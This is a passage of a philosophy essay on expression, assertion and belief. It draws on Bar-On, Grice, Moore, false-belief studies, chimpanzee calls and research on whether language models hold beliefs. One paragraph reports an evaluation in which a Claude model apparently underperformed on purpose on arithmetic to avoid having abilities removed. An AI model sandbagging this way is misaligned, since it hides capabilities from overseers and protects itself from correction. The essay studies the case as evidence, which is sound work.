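Bar-On's account fits deliberate speech less well. Bar-On contrasts spontaneous expression with behaviour that a person engages in only for a specific reason or purpose. But a lawyer who reads out a statement she spent three weeks drafting certainly asserts what it says. The lawyer chose every word for its effect, and the judge may weigh the evidence before deciding whether she believes it. Bar-On can say that the lawyer *tells* the court something without showing her state of mind. In that case many assertions aren't expressive acts in the full sense, and an expressivist who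 wants to cover them needs a looser notion of expression, such as Davis's or Green's.

### Why meaning need not begin with Gricean intentions

Grice imagined how meaning might have developed from natural signs. A creature, X, yelps involuntarily when it is in pain. Later, X yelps on purpose to make another creature, Y, think that X is in pain. Grice then adds further layers of intention and recognition until X can use a sound with no natural connection to its message, because Y can work out what X intends.

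Bar-On (2019), in *Crude Meaning, Brute Thought*, objects that Grice's story gives X thoughts nested like the clauses of a sentence before there is any language. Explaining how animals came to have such thoughts would be about as hard as explaining how they came to have language. Gloria Origgi and Dan Sperber's account has the same difficulty, because they also hold that our ancestors must have been capable of mindreading (attributing mental states to others) before language could emerge.

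Donald Davidson took the opposite view, that there is no genuine thought without language. He held that nobody can believe something without knowing that the belief might be wrong, and that a creature grasps this only by comparing its own view of the world with another speaker's. He concluded that we have no vocabulary for describing the stages between having no thoughts and having them. Bar-On calls this *continuity skepticism* because, on this view, human thought and language have no intelligible natural history.

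Her argument against both philosophers runs roughly as follows:

1. Human language and thought developed from the capacities of creatures without language.
2. If those creatures already had Gricean intentions, we have explained language by assuming something equally hard to explain.
3. If they had no thoughts at all, we cannot explain how thought began.
4. So we should look for creatures whose thoughts and communication resemble ours in some respects without yet having the structure of language.

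The argument gives a reason to look for simpler communication before assuming that meaning began with complicated intentions. It doesn't prove that such creatures existed, and a Gricean may deny that nested thoughts are as puzzling as language.

Bar-On (2021), in *How to do things with nonwords*, adds that children talk with some skill before the age of four or five, when she thinks they first become capable of the mindreading that Grice requires. She also thinks it would be a mistake to go to the other extreme and look only for animals whose signals depend on context for their meaning. The meaning of a bee's dance depends on context, but so does the meaning of a tree's rings, which show the age of that particular tree, and nobody thinks tree rings are a step towards language.

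### Expressive behaviour as a middle stage

Bar-On's candidate for the middle stage is the expressive behaviour that we share with other animals. When a meerkat on guard sees a predator, it gives a warning call and keeps its eyes on the threat, so the others can see where the danger is. The calls also vary with urgency, roughly as "Eagle here!" differs from "Eagle nearby." A cowering dog shows another dog that it is afraid, how afraid it is, what it fears and that it is about to slink away. Bar-On calls such behaviour *Janus-faced* because it points both inward to the animal's state and outward to the object of that state.

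Unlike tree rings, these signals are naturally designed for receivers, and their significance is fairly stable within a group. They differ from Gricean speech because, as Bar-On (2013) puts it in *Origins of Meaning*, the animal shows how things are without intentionally telling, and the receiver recognises this without rationally inferring it. In passages that Włodarczyk quotes, Bar-On says that the caller need not want to share information or intend to affect anyone's state of mind. The receiver may respond just by catching the caller's fear.

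ECOM, a research group that grew out of a joint project by Bar-On and Green, nevertheless says that the purpose of expressive behaviour is to enable "a certain kind of mindreading", by which it means that the receiver perceives the other animal's state of mind. Bar-On can consistently add that the receiver needs no concept of that state, since a dog can see a ferry without having the concept of one. But a sceptic could answer that the second meerkat sees only a posture that usually goes with danger. To answer the sceptic, Bar-On needs evidence that receivers respond to the caller's state of mind and not just to how the caller looks and sounds.

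Davidson used triangles to describe how two creatures relate to an object. In the simplest case, two animals react to a snake and to each other's reactions. In the most advanced case, two people disagree in words about whether the snake is dangerous. Bar-On adds a case in between, in which each animal can perceive what the other is reacting to and anticipate its next move. A dog playing happily by a river might notice that another dog is afraid of the water. Bar-On thinks the first dog could arguably register a difference between its own view of the situation and the other dog's, although it has no words for either.

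Josh Armstrong (2021) also argues that animals can communicate as creatures with minds without having communicative intentions. He appeals to patterns of action and response that function to coordinate what the animals represent. Someone could therefore accept a middle stage but doubt that showing one's emotions is its most important feature.

### From a call to an assertion

Bar-On concedes that animal calls lack propositional content. She describes the states they express as *prepositional* attitudes, because a meerkat can be afraid *of* an eagle or angry *at* a rival without thinking *that* anything is the case. To explain how such a state could have enough structure to be a forerunner of a sentence, she adapts a notation from Sellars in which letters name objects, italics mean red, bold type means blue, and the larger object's letter goes on the left. An italic "a" followed by a bold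 "b" conveys that red a is larger than blue b, although there is no separate word for "red", "blue" or "larger". A dog's cowering similarly conveys several things through different aspects of a single posture. But the dog can't recombine parts of the posture into new messages or use it within a conditional, as speakers can with sentences.

Calls also lack the force of assertions. Bar-On doesn't think that norms of justification apply to the states they express, so it would make no sense to ask a meerkat how it knows that there is an eagle. Millikan had proposed that some calls describe and direct at once, as when a hen's food call means both "food here" and "come and get it". Bar-On distinguishes this from her own point that a call reveals both the caller's state and an object in the world. Neither double role makes a call an assertion, and she claims only that calls are forerunners of language.

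To explain how people could come to express themselves in words, Bar-On describes a little girl, Jenny, who reaches eagerly for a teddy bear. A parent says, "You want Teddy!" Next time Jenny says "Teddy!" as she reaches, and eventually she may just say the word, which partly replaces the reach as an expression of her desire. Words that begin as pure expressions can also take on a grammatical role. "Yuck!" expresses disgust and little else, but it gives rise to "yucky", and then to "This is yucky", which people can deny or use as a premise.

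Both examples involve people who already have a language, so they explain how a child comes to use it, not how language began. Bar-On gives one example in which the teacher cannot speak. A baby chimpanzee that wants to climb on its mother's back at first pulls her down, but in time it only taps her lightly, and she recognises what it wants. This shows how an action can become a signal, but such a signal is still far from a claim that others can accept or dispute.

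Włodarczyk identifies shared attention as a missing step in Bar-On's account. From about nine to twelve months, infants show or point out things apparently just to share their interest with someone, and they check whether the other person is attending. Most animal communication concerns only the two animals involved. An alarm call does draw attention to something else, but the caller may not be trying to direct anyone's attention. Bar-On suggests in passing that some expressive communication involves shared attention. Włodarczyk objects that this relies on the same mental capacities that the Griceans assume, without explaining how they evolved.

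Bar-On's 2021 paper partly answers this objection. She proposes to study communication that uses "proto" Gricean capacities but not full mindreading, and leaves experiments to establish which animals have these capacities. This makes her proposal easier to test but brings her closer to Griceans such as the psychologist Michael Tomasello, who already recognises intermediate stages. The proposal still doesn't explain how such communication came to include assertions.

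### What a machine would need

*Expression and Meaning* and *Crude Meaning, Brute Thought* are about people and animals, so applying Bar-On's account to machines extends it. The automatic road sign s-expresses the proposition that the bridge is closed as well as any driver's sentence does, but concluding from this that the sign expresses a belief would confuse the product with an act.

For a chatbot to express the belief that the bridge is closed, it would have to meet three conditions:

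- it has that belief, or a state enough like it;
- producing the sentence is something the chatbot does, and not just something that happens in one of its parts;
- the sentence comes directly from the belief.

The chatbot wouldn't need the concept of belief or any intention to indicate what it believes, so in those respects Bar-On asks less of it than Davis does. But a reliable match between its sentences and its states wouldn't be enough. If it produced "The bridge is closed" only because people tend to write that in similar conversations, the sentence would not come from a belief that the bridge is closed, even if the chatbot had that belief.

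Bar-On suggests that the contents of a creature's thoughts can't go beyond what it has the means to communicate. This limits the thoughts we should attribute to a meerkat, but it doesn't imply that a chatbot with all of English available to it has any thoughts to communicate.

Her distinction also helps interpret what chatbots say about themselves. Perez and Long (2023), in *Towards Evaluating AI Systems*, argued that the self-reports of language models at the time were spurious, often because they reflected what humans would say. A chatbot that writes "I'm in pain" for that reason has produced the same sentence as someone avowing pain, but it has not avowed anything. Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025), in *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, tested whether a particular kind of self-directed processing makes models describe having experiences.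 On Bar-On's account, the frequency of such descriptions can't settle whether any of them is an avowal, because that depends on whether the words come from the state they describe.

Other models deny having experiences. *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Small Large Language Models* (2026) found that the models it tested attributed consciousness to humans but not to themselves. The researchers also used classifiers trained to detect a model's underlying beliefs, and found no clear evidence that the denials were untruthful. This is a reasonable way to test whether a report matches what a model believes about itself. But an avowal of pain expresses pain and need not rest on a belief about pain, so a test for beliefs might miss it. A denial of sentience can only be a report, because there is no felt state of lacking sentience for an avowal to express. It is therefore fair to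 ask what the denial is based on.

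## Whether a speaker needs the concepts of belief and intention

On Bar-On's account, a three-year-old can express the belief that the bridge is closed without having the concept of belief. Most people would say that she can also *assert* that it is closed, and this causes trouble for intentionalists. The argument against them has four steps:

1. To assert something, a speaker must have an intention about what an addressee will believe.
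2. Nobody can have an intention about a belief without having the concept of belief.
3. Some speakers lack the concept of belief.
4. Those speakers make assertions.

These steps cannot all be true. Critics of Grice reject step 1. A Gricean can reject step 3 by arguing that even very young children understand belief, or step 4 by arguing that they don't fully assert anything. Richard Moore, in *Gricean Communication and Cognitive Development*, modifies step 1 but keeps the rest of Grice's account. He distinguishes a global objection, that creatures without the concept of belief can't communicate in Grice's way at all, from a local one, that they might make requests but could not inform anyone of anything. Asserting is a way of informing people, so the local objection alone would refute intentionalism about assertion.

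Step 2 depends on what it takes to have the concept of belief. Davidson wrote that "error is what gives belief its point", and many philosophers and psychologists agree that someone who doesn't realise that beliefs can be false has not yet grasped what a belief is. Most of the evidence on step 3 therefore concerns false beliefs.

### What young children understand

Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced the standard *false-belief task* in 1983. A child hears a story about a boy, Maxi, who puts chocolate in a cupboard and goes out to play. While he is away, his mother moves it to a different cupboard. The experimenter asks where Maxi will look for it. A child who understands that Maxi has a false belief will choose the first cupboard. Most children begin to answer correctly at about four, and most three-year-olds choose the cupboard where the chocolate really is.

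Children start making statements long before that. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, give the example of a toddler who answers "What did you do today?" with "Zoo!" Many two-year-olds will say "no" to an adult who calls a cat a dog, and can learn from a carer that a supposed dinosaur is a rhinoceros. Williams and Bayne also cite experiments by Hannes Rakoczy and Michael Tomasello (2009) as evidence that young children have a "rudimentary grasp" of the norms of assertion. So children seem to make and dispute statements for a year or more before they pass the test. If failing it means lacking the concept of belief, steps 3 and 4 are true of ordinary three-year-olds.

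But a child might fail a false-belief test for some other reason. Powell, Hobbs and colleagues (2017) describe the possibility that answering a direct question about what someone would do leaves a toddler with too few mental resources to think about the false belief. Psychologists have therefore designed tests without questions. Onishi and Baillargeon (2005) reported that 15-month-olds looked longer, as if surprised, when an adult's reach for a toy didn't match her false belief about where it was. Other researchers record where a child looks just before someone acts, a method called *anticipatory looking*. Baillargeon, Scott and Bian (2016) review such evidence and include false beliefs among the mental states infants may be able to reason about.

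Woo (2022), in *Toddlers' social evaluations of agents who act on false beliefs*, tested the preferences of 118 children aged 15 months. In the experiments, a character wanted one of two toys, each in its own box, and someone swapped the toys while the character was away. Two onlookers then each opened a box. The toddlers preferred the onlooker who opened the box with the wanted toy if both onlookers had seen the swap, and the one who opened the box where that toy used to be if neither had. They seemed to favour the onlooker who was trying to help, even when a false belief led her to open the wrong box.

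Attempts to replicate the anticipatory-looking results have largely failed. In a preregistered study, Kulke and co-workers (2018) repeated four influential tasks with the original materials. Only one reliably gave the original result, and it stopped doing so once they removed features that might have explained the result in another way. Doerrenberg, Rakoczy and Liszkowski (2018) tested 66 two-year-olds with several methods and could not reproduce the earlier findings with anticipatory looking or with a task in which children communicate spontaneously with an adult. Kaltefleiter and co-workers (2022) followed a large group of children from age two to four. The children looked to the correct place more often than chance in one false-belief condition and less often than chance in the other. Their performance did not improve with age, although children learn to answer the question about Maxi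 during these years.

*Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* (2025) reports a larger study, run across several laboratories, that tested something easier: whether people's anticipatory looks distinguish between someone who knows where a thing is and someone who doesn't. The looks of 703 adults clearly did, but those of 521 toddlers aged 18 to 27 months did not differ in the way the researchers had predicted. In pilot studies, toddlers had correctly anticipated actions from a person's goal, so they could follow that part of the task. The researchers leave open whether toddlers can't tell knowledge from ignorance or the method fails to reveal that they can.

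These results weaken the case for rejecting step 3, but they don't establish that toddlers lack the concept of belief. They mostly concern a single method, and Woo's experiments used another. Moll, Ni and Stekeler (2022) offer a compromise, on which children come to understand belief in two stages. Infants and toddlers have a practical understanding, which lets them respond well to a misinformed person they are dealing with. At preschool age they become able to reflect on that person's view and judge that it is wrong. Practical understanding may not be enough for assertion as Grice describes it, even though people usually assert things to someone they are dealing with. Grice's speaker has to intend the listener to have a belief that the listener doesn't yet have, which is harder than responding to a mistake someone is already making.

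The remaining option is to reject step 4. Williams and Bayne compare a toddler who says "Zoo!" to one who takes a few unsteady steps but can't yet fully walk. They call such remarks *proto-assertions*, which have only some features of assertion or have them only in a limited form. Mitchell Green and Jan Michel disagree, holding that assertion does not come in degrees. Even if Williams and Bayne are right, their view helps intentionalists only if the missing feature is an intention about belief. The three-year-old in the back seat has told her father something true that he can act on and ask her to justify. An intentionalist who says her remark is only partly an assertion needs a reason independent of intentionalism.

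### Autistic speakers

Kathrin Glüer and Peter Pagin make a related argument about more fluent speakers in *Meaning Theory and Autistic Speakers* (2003). They oppose theories, such as Grice's and David Lewis's, that explain linguistic meaning by thoughts about thoughts. They argue that some autistic people clearly speak a language but have a severely impaired understanding of what it is to have beliefs. If so, a theory that requires every speaker to think about beliefs is false. It would be much less plausible to say that these people are only learning to assert.

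The research Glüer and Pagin drew on used false-belief tests like Maxi's. In a well-known 1985 study, Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith found that 16 of 20 autistic children failed such a test, which most younger, typically developing children passed. According to The Grice Club (2011), a blog about Grice's philosophy, Glüer and Pagin rely on people with a *verbal mental age* of eight to ten, meaning that they do as well on language tests as typical children of that age. The blog also reports an objection by a critic named Plug, who points out that these scores come from vocabulary tests. A large vocabulary doesn't show what a person is doing when she uses the words.

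More seriously, failing a false-belief task is weak evidence that someone lacks the concept of belief. The task is verbal, so performance depends partly on language skills. Four of the twenty autistic children in the 1985 study passed it, and many autistic adults pass it too. In a 2019 review, Morton Ann Gernsbacher and Melanie Yergeau argued that the evidence doesn't support the claim that autistic people lack a theory of mind. They found that some of the original results had failed to replicate and that different tests of mindreading often gave inconsistent results.

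Glüer and Pagin don't need that general claim, because a single fluent speaker without the concept of belief would be enough. But they need to show that some person lacks the concept, and a failed test doesn't show this. Griceans can also reply that people may have a specialised ability to work out what speakers intend that works well even in someone who has trouble predicting where Maxi will look. Research on how autistic people interpret what others say is too inconsistent to settle whether this is right. The reply would be more convincing if its defenders could say what evidence would count against it, since otherwise they could credit any competent speaker with this ability.

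### Chimpanzees and ignorant companions

Chimpanzees are relevant to intentionalism because they may be able to intend to inform others without having the concept of belief. If they can, young children might be able to as well. Chimpanzees are not direct counterexamples, though, because few people would say that a chimpanzee's alarm call is an assertion.

Crockford, Wittig and colleagues (2012), in *Wild chimpanzees inform ignorant group members of danger*, placed a model viper where they expected chimpanzees to walk and observed how 33 of them reacted. The chimpanzees were more likely to call if their companions had not seen the snake or had not been there when others gave alarm calls. Neither the caller's excitement nor the degree of danger explained this difference. But companions who haven't seen a snake also behave differently from those who have, and may walk straight towards it. A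 chimpanzee could respond to that behaviour without considering what its companions know.

Crockford, Wittig and Zuberbühler (2017), in *Vocalizing in chimpanzees is influenced by social-cognitive processes*, tried to rule this out. They hid a loudspeaker near a path and played either a chimpanzee's "rest hoo", which has nothing to do with danger, or an "alert hoo", which chimpanzees give when they see a snake. The chimpanzee that heard the call walked on for five to ten metres and came across a model snake. With no caller to watch, it could rely only on the recording. In 21 trials with ten chimpanzees, the listeners called more after a rest hoo than after an alert hoo, and were more likely to look back and forth between the snake and the loudspeaker. They behaved as if the unseen chimpanzee needed a warning only when it had given a rest hoo.

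The same paper analyses 37 trials in which 22 chimpanzees found a model snake with real companions nearby. In 14 trials the finder moved to a place where it could see both the snake and the others, and looked back and forth between them. It always kept this up until a companion had seen the snake. In 6 of the 15 trials in which the finder gave no signal, a companion passed within a metre of the snake, apparently without noticing it. This never happened in the 22 trials with a signal.

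The researchers say they can't completely rule out two simpler explanations. The chimpanzees may have learned to associate snakes with certain behaviour in others, or they may have seen that a companion was in danger without thinking about what the companion knew. The second is quite plausible, since a chimpanzee that fears for a companion only has to remember that the companion hasn't yet reacted to the snake, without thinking of the companion as ignorant.

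Other studies leave the same question open. *Chimpanzee Alarm Call Production Meets Key Criteria for Intentionality* (2013) used a snake model that could move. As Taylor, Adue and colleagues summarise it, chimpanzees called no more in company than alone, and close social bonds mattered most. *Information transfer efficiency differs in wild chimpanzees and bonobos* describes 41 experiments with 82 apes. Chimpanzees who arrived late had usually heard a call before they saw the snake, and 12.9 per cent of them startled, compared with 42.7 per cent of late-arriving bonobos. The calls would have been just as useful if the callers had only been expressing fear.

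*The motivation to inform others* (Taylor, Adue and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that showed nine male chimpanzees a large mechanical spider, which they could not have met in the wild. Each first saw it alone. The second time, five had company and four were alone again. Three of the five called, compared with one of the four, but this difference was not statistically significant. Those in company looked at the spider for significantly longer, an average of 18.8 seconds against 9.75. None of the companions had seen the spider, so the experiment can't separate the effect of company from the effect of *ignorant* company.

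Even if chimpanzees keep track of who has seen a snake, they may not understand that anyone can have a false belief about one. Crockford and colleagues cite an anticipatory-looking experiment in which chimpanzees seemed to solve a false-belief task, but that method has proved unreliable with toddlers.

### Moore's less demanding intentions

Sperber thinks that Gricean communication involves several layers of thoughts about thoughts, and that humans have an innate capacity for handling them easily. Moore objects that this only stipulates that evolution solved the problem at some point. He also cites a study in which ten- and eleven-year-olds did slightly better than chance at following three layers and no better than chance at following four, the number Sperber's account requires. A defender could reply that the innate mechanism works only in conversation and doesn't help children answer questions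 about stories. But then children might have the right intentions without being able to use the concept of belief in general reasoning, which makes it unclear whether the reply rejects step 3 or step 2.

Moore instead argues that Grice's conditions are easier to meet than they look. He imagines an early human who finds edible roots and needs a digging stick that a companion is carrying. Pointing at the ground achieves nothing if the companion isn't looking. Jumping up and down may get the companion's attention, but it doesn't show what the finder wants. So the finder catches the companion's eye, which Moore calls an *act of address*, and then points, which he calls a *sign*.

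On Moore's version of Grice's analysis, a speaker must intend the hearer to respond in some way, intend the hearer to recognise that first intention, and have no intention to deceive the hearer about either. The finder catches his companion's eye because he wants her to see that the gesture is meant for her, and then points because he wants her to look at the ground. Moore argues that this is enough to meet the second condition. The finder needs two intentions, that she attend to his gesture and that she look at the ground, and neither contains the other. He doesn't have to represent his own intentions as intentions.

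Moore also suggests a test for whether an animal communicates like this. An animal that does should try a different gesture if its companion saw the first one but misunderstood it, and try harder to get the companion's attention if the companion didn't see it.

This answers the global objection fairly well. To answer the local objection, Moore replaces the intention that the hearer *believe* something with an intention that she see it, attend to it or turn her eyes towards it. The table applies his alternatives to the child in the back seat and adds another, the intention that her father know something.

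| What the child intends her father to do | What she must be able to think about | Possible when the bridge is out of sight? |
|---|---|---|
| Believe that the bridge is closed | Belief | Yes |
| Know that it is closed | Knowledge and ignorance | Yes |
| See that it is closed | Seeing | No |
| Attend to the barrier | Attention | No |
| Turn his eyes towards the barrier | Behaviour | No |

Moore's own alternatives work well when the child points at the barrier and calls, "Daddy! Closed!", but not when she tells her grandmother about it at dinner, where there is nothing to look at. They fail for the same reason when a toddler answers "Zoo!" Talking about absent things is a large part of what assertion is for, so an account of assertion has to cover these cases.

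An intentionalist account could cover young children if it required only the intention that someone *know* something. A child could want her grandmother to know about the bridge without understanding that her grandmother might be wrong about it. This requires less than understanding false belief, and chimpanzees may already be close to it if they call in order to inform ignorant companions. But in the study of 521 toddlers, researchers tested for this distinction between knowledge and ignorance and did not find it. A child who could form only this kind of intention also couldn't lie, because nobody can know something false. Moore similarly allows that deception may require the concept of belief.

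Another problem with Moore's account is that it blurs the difference between asserting and requesting, since, as Moore admits, getting someone to attend to something looks like a directive. This would not trouble Schiller, who thinks that assertions are directives. But other intentionalists lose this distinction, which is one of the main attractions of their theory, at least for the youngest speakers.

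On the other hand, Moore can explain why children speak before they pass the false-belief task. He suggests that simple communication helps children acquire language, and that language then helps them think about beliefs, for example by letting them put one clause inside another, as in "Y saw that X saw that the bridge was closed." If communication already required the concept of belief, it could not help children acquire that concept. Battich (2018), in *Are Non-Human Primates Gricean?*, notes that the standard view would also make ape communication radically different in kind from ours. On Moore's view, the difference is one of range and complexity.

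### Whether Moore's version is still intentionalist

Moore's act of address resembles Green's idea of openness, because the finder makes it obvious that he is pointing for someone. Moore also agrees with Green and Bar-On that facial expressions and posture can help an audience recognise what someone wants.

The accounts still disagree about solitary speech. On Moore's account, a speaker must want a response from somebody, so the man who mutters alone in his car communicates nothing, though Bar-On holds that he still expresses his belief. Joan of Arc is less of a problem for Moore than for Grice, because she can want her judges to attend to what she says even if she knows they won't believe it.

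Bar-On and Moore also explain the same behaviour differently. Suppose a chimpanzee calls when it sees a snake. Bar-On says the call comes from the caller's state of mind, such as fear of the snake. Moore says a chimpanzee that communicates in Grice's way calls because it wants its companion to do something. The loudspeaker experiment seems to favour Moore, since fear of the snake alone would not explain why the chimpanzees called more after a rest hoo. But Bar-On can say that the call expresses fear *for* the companion, which is close to the simpler explanation that the researchers could not rule out. Moore's test would be more informative, because an animal that only expressed its fear would have no reason to choose a new gesture when its companion misunderstood the old one.

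### The same argument against the expressivists

A version of the same argument applies to Davis's account, because his speaker also has an intention about a belief, though the belief is her own. His account might escape the argument if children could apply the concept of belief to themselves before applying it to others. A variant of the false-belief task counts against this. An experimenter shows a child a sweet packet, and the child says that there are sweets in it. The packet turns out to contain pencils. When the experimenter asks what she first thought was inside, a typical three-year-old says "pencils". Children seem to learn to recognise their own false beliefs at about the same age as other people's.

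Davis could reply that a speaker only has to identify what she believes now, and that the child may have forgotten what she thought before. But it is hard to test whether a three-year-old can identify her present beliefs. If someone asks her what she thinks is in the packet, she can answer correctly just by saying what is in it, without thinking about her beliefs. So the evidence doesn't prove that Davis's account excludes young children, but it gives little reason to think the account includes them.

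Both of Green's definitions of assertion require the speaker to act openly. If acting openly requires an intention about her own intention, young children may not meet either definition. Green could borrow Moore's idea and say that a child speaks openly if she makes sure she has someone's attention. His definition in terms of commitment would then require only that she have some grasp of being answerable for what she says. A two-year-old who says "no" when someone calls a cat a dog seems to understand that statements can be wrong, and one who accepts the correction that her "dinosaur" is a rhinoceros applies this to her own statements. This version fits the ages at which children make and dispute statements better than any account that requires the concept of belief. Green would still have to decide whether children who have only begun to grasp what they are answerable for can assert, since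 he doubts that an act can be partly an assertion.

The argument does not undermine Bar-On's account of expression. That account would be too broad as an account of assertion, however, because people can voice what is on their minds without asserting anything, as Bar-On accepts.

So something has to be added to an expressed belief to make it an assertion. If we add an intention to inform someone, the child needs at least what Moore requires. If we add an understanding of when it is proper to say something, she needs what Green's second definition requires. Bar-On avoids the argument about concepts only by leaving open what has to be added.

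## Whether language models have beliefs to express and intentions to act on

A three-year-old who sees a barrier at a bridge believes that the bridge is closed, though she may not yet be able to think about beliefs. A chatbot, by contrast, uses the words "believe" and "intend" fluently and can explain why Maxi looks in the wrong cupboard in the false-belief task, but philosophers dispute whether it believes or intends anything.

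This affects how demanding each account is. Bar-On's account of expression is the easiest for the child to satisfy, but it may be hard for a machine to meet, since a good grasp of the concept of belief doesn't help a speaker who has no belief to express. Davis and the intentionalists let a speaker assert what she doesn't believe, but they require her to have intentions.

### Being able to hold a belief back

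Bernard Williams thought that asserting involves deciding whether to say what one believes. In his 1970 essay *Deciding to Believe*, he imagined a machine that gathers information about its surroundings and prints sentences that match its internal states. He denied that the machine would be asserting anything, because those states would determine what it printed. A person who believes a bridge is closed, by contrast, can say so, keep quiet or lie.

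This is compatible with Williams's view that sincere assertions are direct expressions of belief. A speaker who could have withheld a belief can still express it without planning what anyone will think. The condition needn't exclude young children either, since a three-year-old who can't yet plan a convincing lie can refuse to say who ate the biscuits.

The road sign clearly fails the condition, but it is less obvious that a chatbot does. In 2024 Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems, gave several models arithmetic questions and access to a document indicating that high scores would lead developers to remove some of their abilities. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet got more questions wrong than when high scores had no such consequence. It seems to have held back answers it could have given. That is the kind of gap Williams had in mind, if being able to produce the right answer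 amounts to believing it.

### What would count as a belief inside a network

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue that we can tell from a chatbot's behaviour that it has beliefs (described in Millière and Buckner 2026, *The Philosophy of Language Models*). They argue that we reliably recognise when someone answers a question, and that by the same standards chatbots answer questions. Since answering a question presupposes beliefs and intentions, they conclude that chatbots have both. A sceptic can reply that a chatbot "answers" only in the sense that a calculator does, and that this presupposes nothing about its mind.

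Other philosophers look for beliefs inside the network. Daniel Herrmann and Ben Levinstein propose four conditions that an internal state must meet to count as belief-like. The table shows how these conditions apply to the bridge.

| Condition | What it requires | In the case of the bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The state tracks the truth | The model tends to represent the bridge as closed when it is closed |
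| Coherence | The model's states are consistent with each other | It doesn't also represent the bridge as open |
| Uniformity | One method of reading the states works for every subject | The method also works for claims about chemistry |
| Use | The state guides what the model produces | Changing the state changes the routes the model suggests |

Researchers look for such states with a *probe*, a simple classifier trained to predict something from a network's internal activity, such as whether the sentence the network is processing is true. Levinstein and Herrmann found that probes trained on a set of statements did worse than chance on the negations of those statements. Such a probe might classify both "The bridge is closed" and "The bridge is not closed" as true. The probes had probably learned to detect something that often accompanies truth, such as being a simple positive sentence of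 the kind found on Wikipedia.

The probes may be at fault. Lennart Bürger, Fred Hamprecht and Boaz Nadler reported in 2024 that several models distinguish true from false statements along two directions in their internal activity, one of which reverses when a sentence is negated. A classifier that accounted for this detected simple falsehoods with 94 per cent accuracy. This result makes the coherence condition easier to meet, but it doesn't show that the models use what the classifier detects.

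To test whether a model uses an internal state, researchers have to change that state and see whether the model's behaviour changes. The best-known example is Othello-GPT, a small model trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Researchers could read the position of the pieces from its internal activity. When they altered that activity as if a piece had changed colour, the model's next move changed to one that was legal on the altered board. But later work suggests that the model relies on many local rules, some of which conflict, so it meets the criterion of use better than that of coherence.

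Degrees of belief are harder to measure. Millière and Buckner report an argument by Geoff Keeling and Winnie Street that all three standard methods are unreliable. Asking a model how confident it is gives an answer that depends partly on chance. Asking the same question many times gives results that depend on settings the user controls. The third method uses the probability the model assigns to its words, but that probability does not measure its confidence in the claim. A model may give "The bridge is closed" a low probability because "The bridge is shut" is an equally good wording.

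The use condition matters most for Bar-On's account, which requires a sentence to come from the belief it expresses. If researchers found a state that represented the bridge as closed, and altering it stopped the chatbot from writing "The bridge is closed," they would have good evidence that the sentence came from that state and not just from how people tend to write. Nobody has yet identified states in a large chatbot that clearly meet all four conditions. The evidence is strongest for narrow tasks such as Othello, where researchers know exactly what the model should represent.

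### Moore's paradox as a test

The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed that "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" could well be true, yet nobody can sensibly assert it. A speaker who asserts the first half represents herself as believing that it is raining, and in the second half she denies believing it. The oddity disappears if she is only reading the first half aloud, so a listener who notices this has noticed a difference between asserting and reciting.

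Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested whether language models treat it as odd to assert something and then deny believing it. They took 200 simple claims, such as "The side gate is closed", and turned each into three remarks by a woman called Robin. The *Moorean* version ended "but I don't believe that", a harmless version ended "but that's okay", and a contradictory version ended "but it isn't". Twelve models, eleven of them open-weight models that anyone can download and the other Claude Haiku 5.5, judged whether what Robin said made sense, with and without writing out their reasoning first. Overall, they accepted the harmless version most often, the Moorean version less often and the contradiction least often, which is also how people rank the sentences.

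To test whether the models had just memorised that sentences of this form are bad, the researchers reworded the second half of the sentence or put other material between the halves. No family of models accepted the altered sentences more often than the original. The researchers then kept the words the same and changed what Robin was doing. In the new scenario, a teacher asks each pupil to read out the sentence on a worksheet and add a comment. Robin's worksheet has "The side gate is closed," and she says, "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that."

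The table shows how many percentage points this setting added to the average acceptance rate. In the last row, Robin says, "It's my turn, but I don't believe that," a Moorean sentence that she isn't reading from the worksheet.

| Robin's remark | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Moorean sentence, first half read aloud | +53 | +40 |
| Harmless sentence, first half read aloud | +6 | +15 |
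| Moorean sentence, not read aloud | −4 | +10 |

So most of the models were responding to whether Robin was reading or asserting, and not just to the classroom.

The second half of the study examined whether these judgements came from reasoning about the speaker, using the Rational Speech Act framework, in which a listener works out what situation would lead a speaker to choose her words. What the listener infers depends on which norm the speaker follows. A *belief norm* lets her assert only what she believes, and an *evidence norm* lets her assert only what her evidence justifies.

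| Robin's situation | Is the Moorean sentence true? | May she say it under the belief norm? | May she say it under the evidence norm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gate is closed, and she has evidence for this and believes it | No | No | No |
| The gate is closed, but she has no evidence and no opinion | Yes | No | No |
| The gate is closed and her evidence shows it, but she believes it is open | Yes | No | Yes |
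| The gate is open and she knows it, but she is reading "The gate is closed" aloud | No | Yes | Yes |

In this framework, a speaker chooses among the sentences she may say and prefers the more informative ones, which are true in fewer situations. In the last row, Robin may say "The gate is closed", which is true in three of the four situations, or the Moorean sentence, which is true in two. Each sentence is weighted by one over the number of situations in which it is true, here 1/3 and 1/2, so she chooses the first with a probability of 40 per cent and the second with 60 per cent. The listener considers only the situations in which the speaker might have said what he heard. If she follows the evidence norm, a Moorean sentence leaves him with the last two rows, and the researchers treat this as the right answer.

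Zheng and colleagues then used 12 situations and four possible remarks. In separate prompts, each model rated how likely Robin was to make each remark in a given situation, and how likely each situation was given her remark. Most models' ratings of what Robin would say followed the belief norm. For example, if she had good evidence that a glass skywalk was safe but couldn't believe it, they rated her as likely to say that it wasn't safe.

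When the models interpreted what Robin said, they often stopped following that norm. The researchers counted how often a model, as a listener, rated it as possible that Robin was in a situation where the same model's own ratings ruled out the Moorean sentence. This happened in 2 to 34 per cent of such situations without reasoning, depending on the model family, and in 27 to 58 per cent with reasoning. The two sets of ratings agreed in every situation for only 4 of the 24 combinations of model and setting.

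The models' written reasoning suggests that they relied on a learned rule. When Robin's remark was given without context, the models inferred from a rule about assertion that the sentence made no sense in 70 per cent of the reasoning traces. They never used Robin's evidence and beliefs to work out what she could assert. In the skywalk case, where the researchers considered the Moorean sentence acceptable, Haiku invoked the rule every time and rejected the sentence about half the time.

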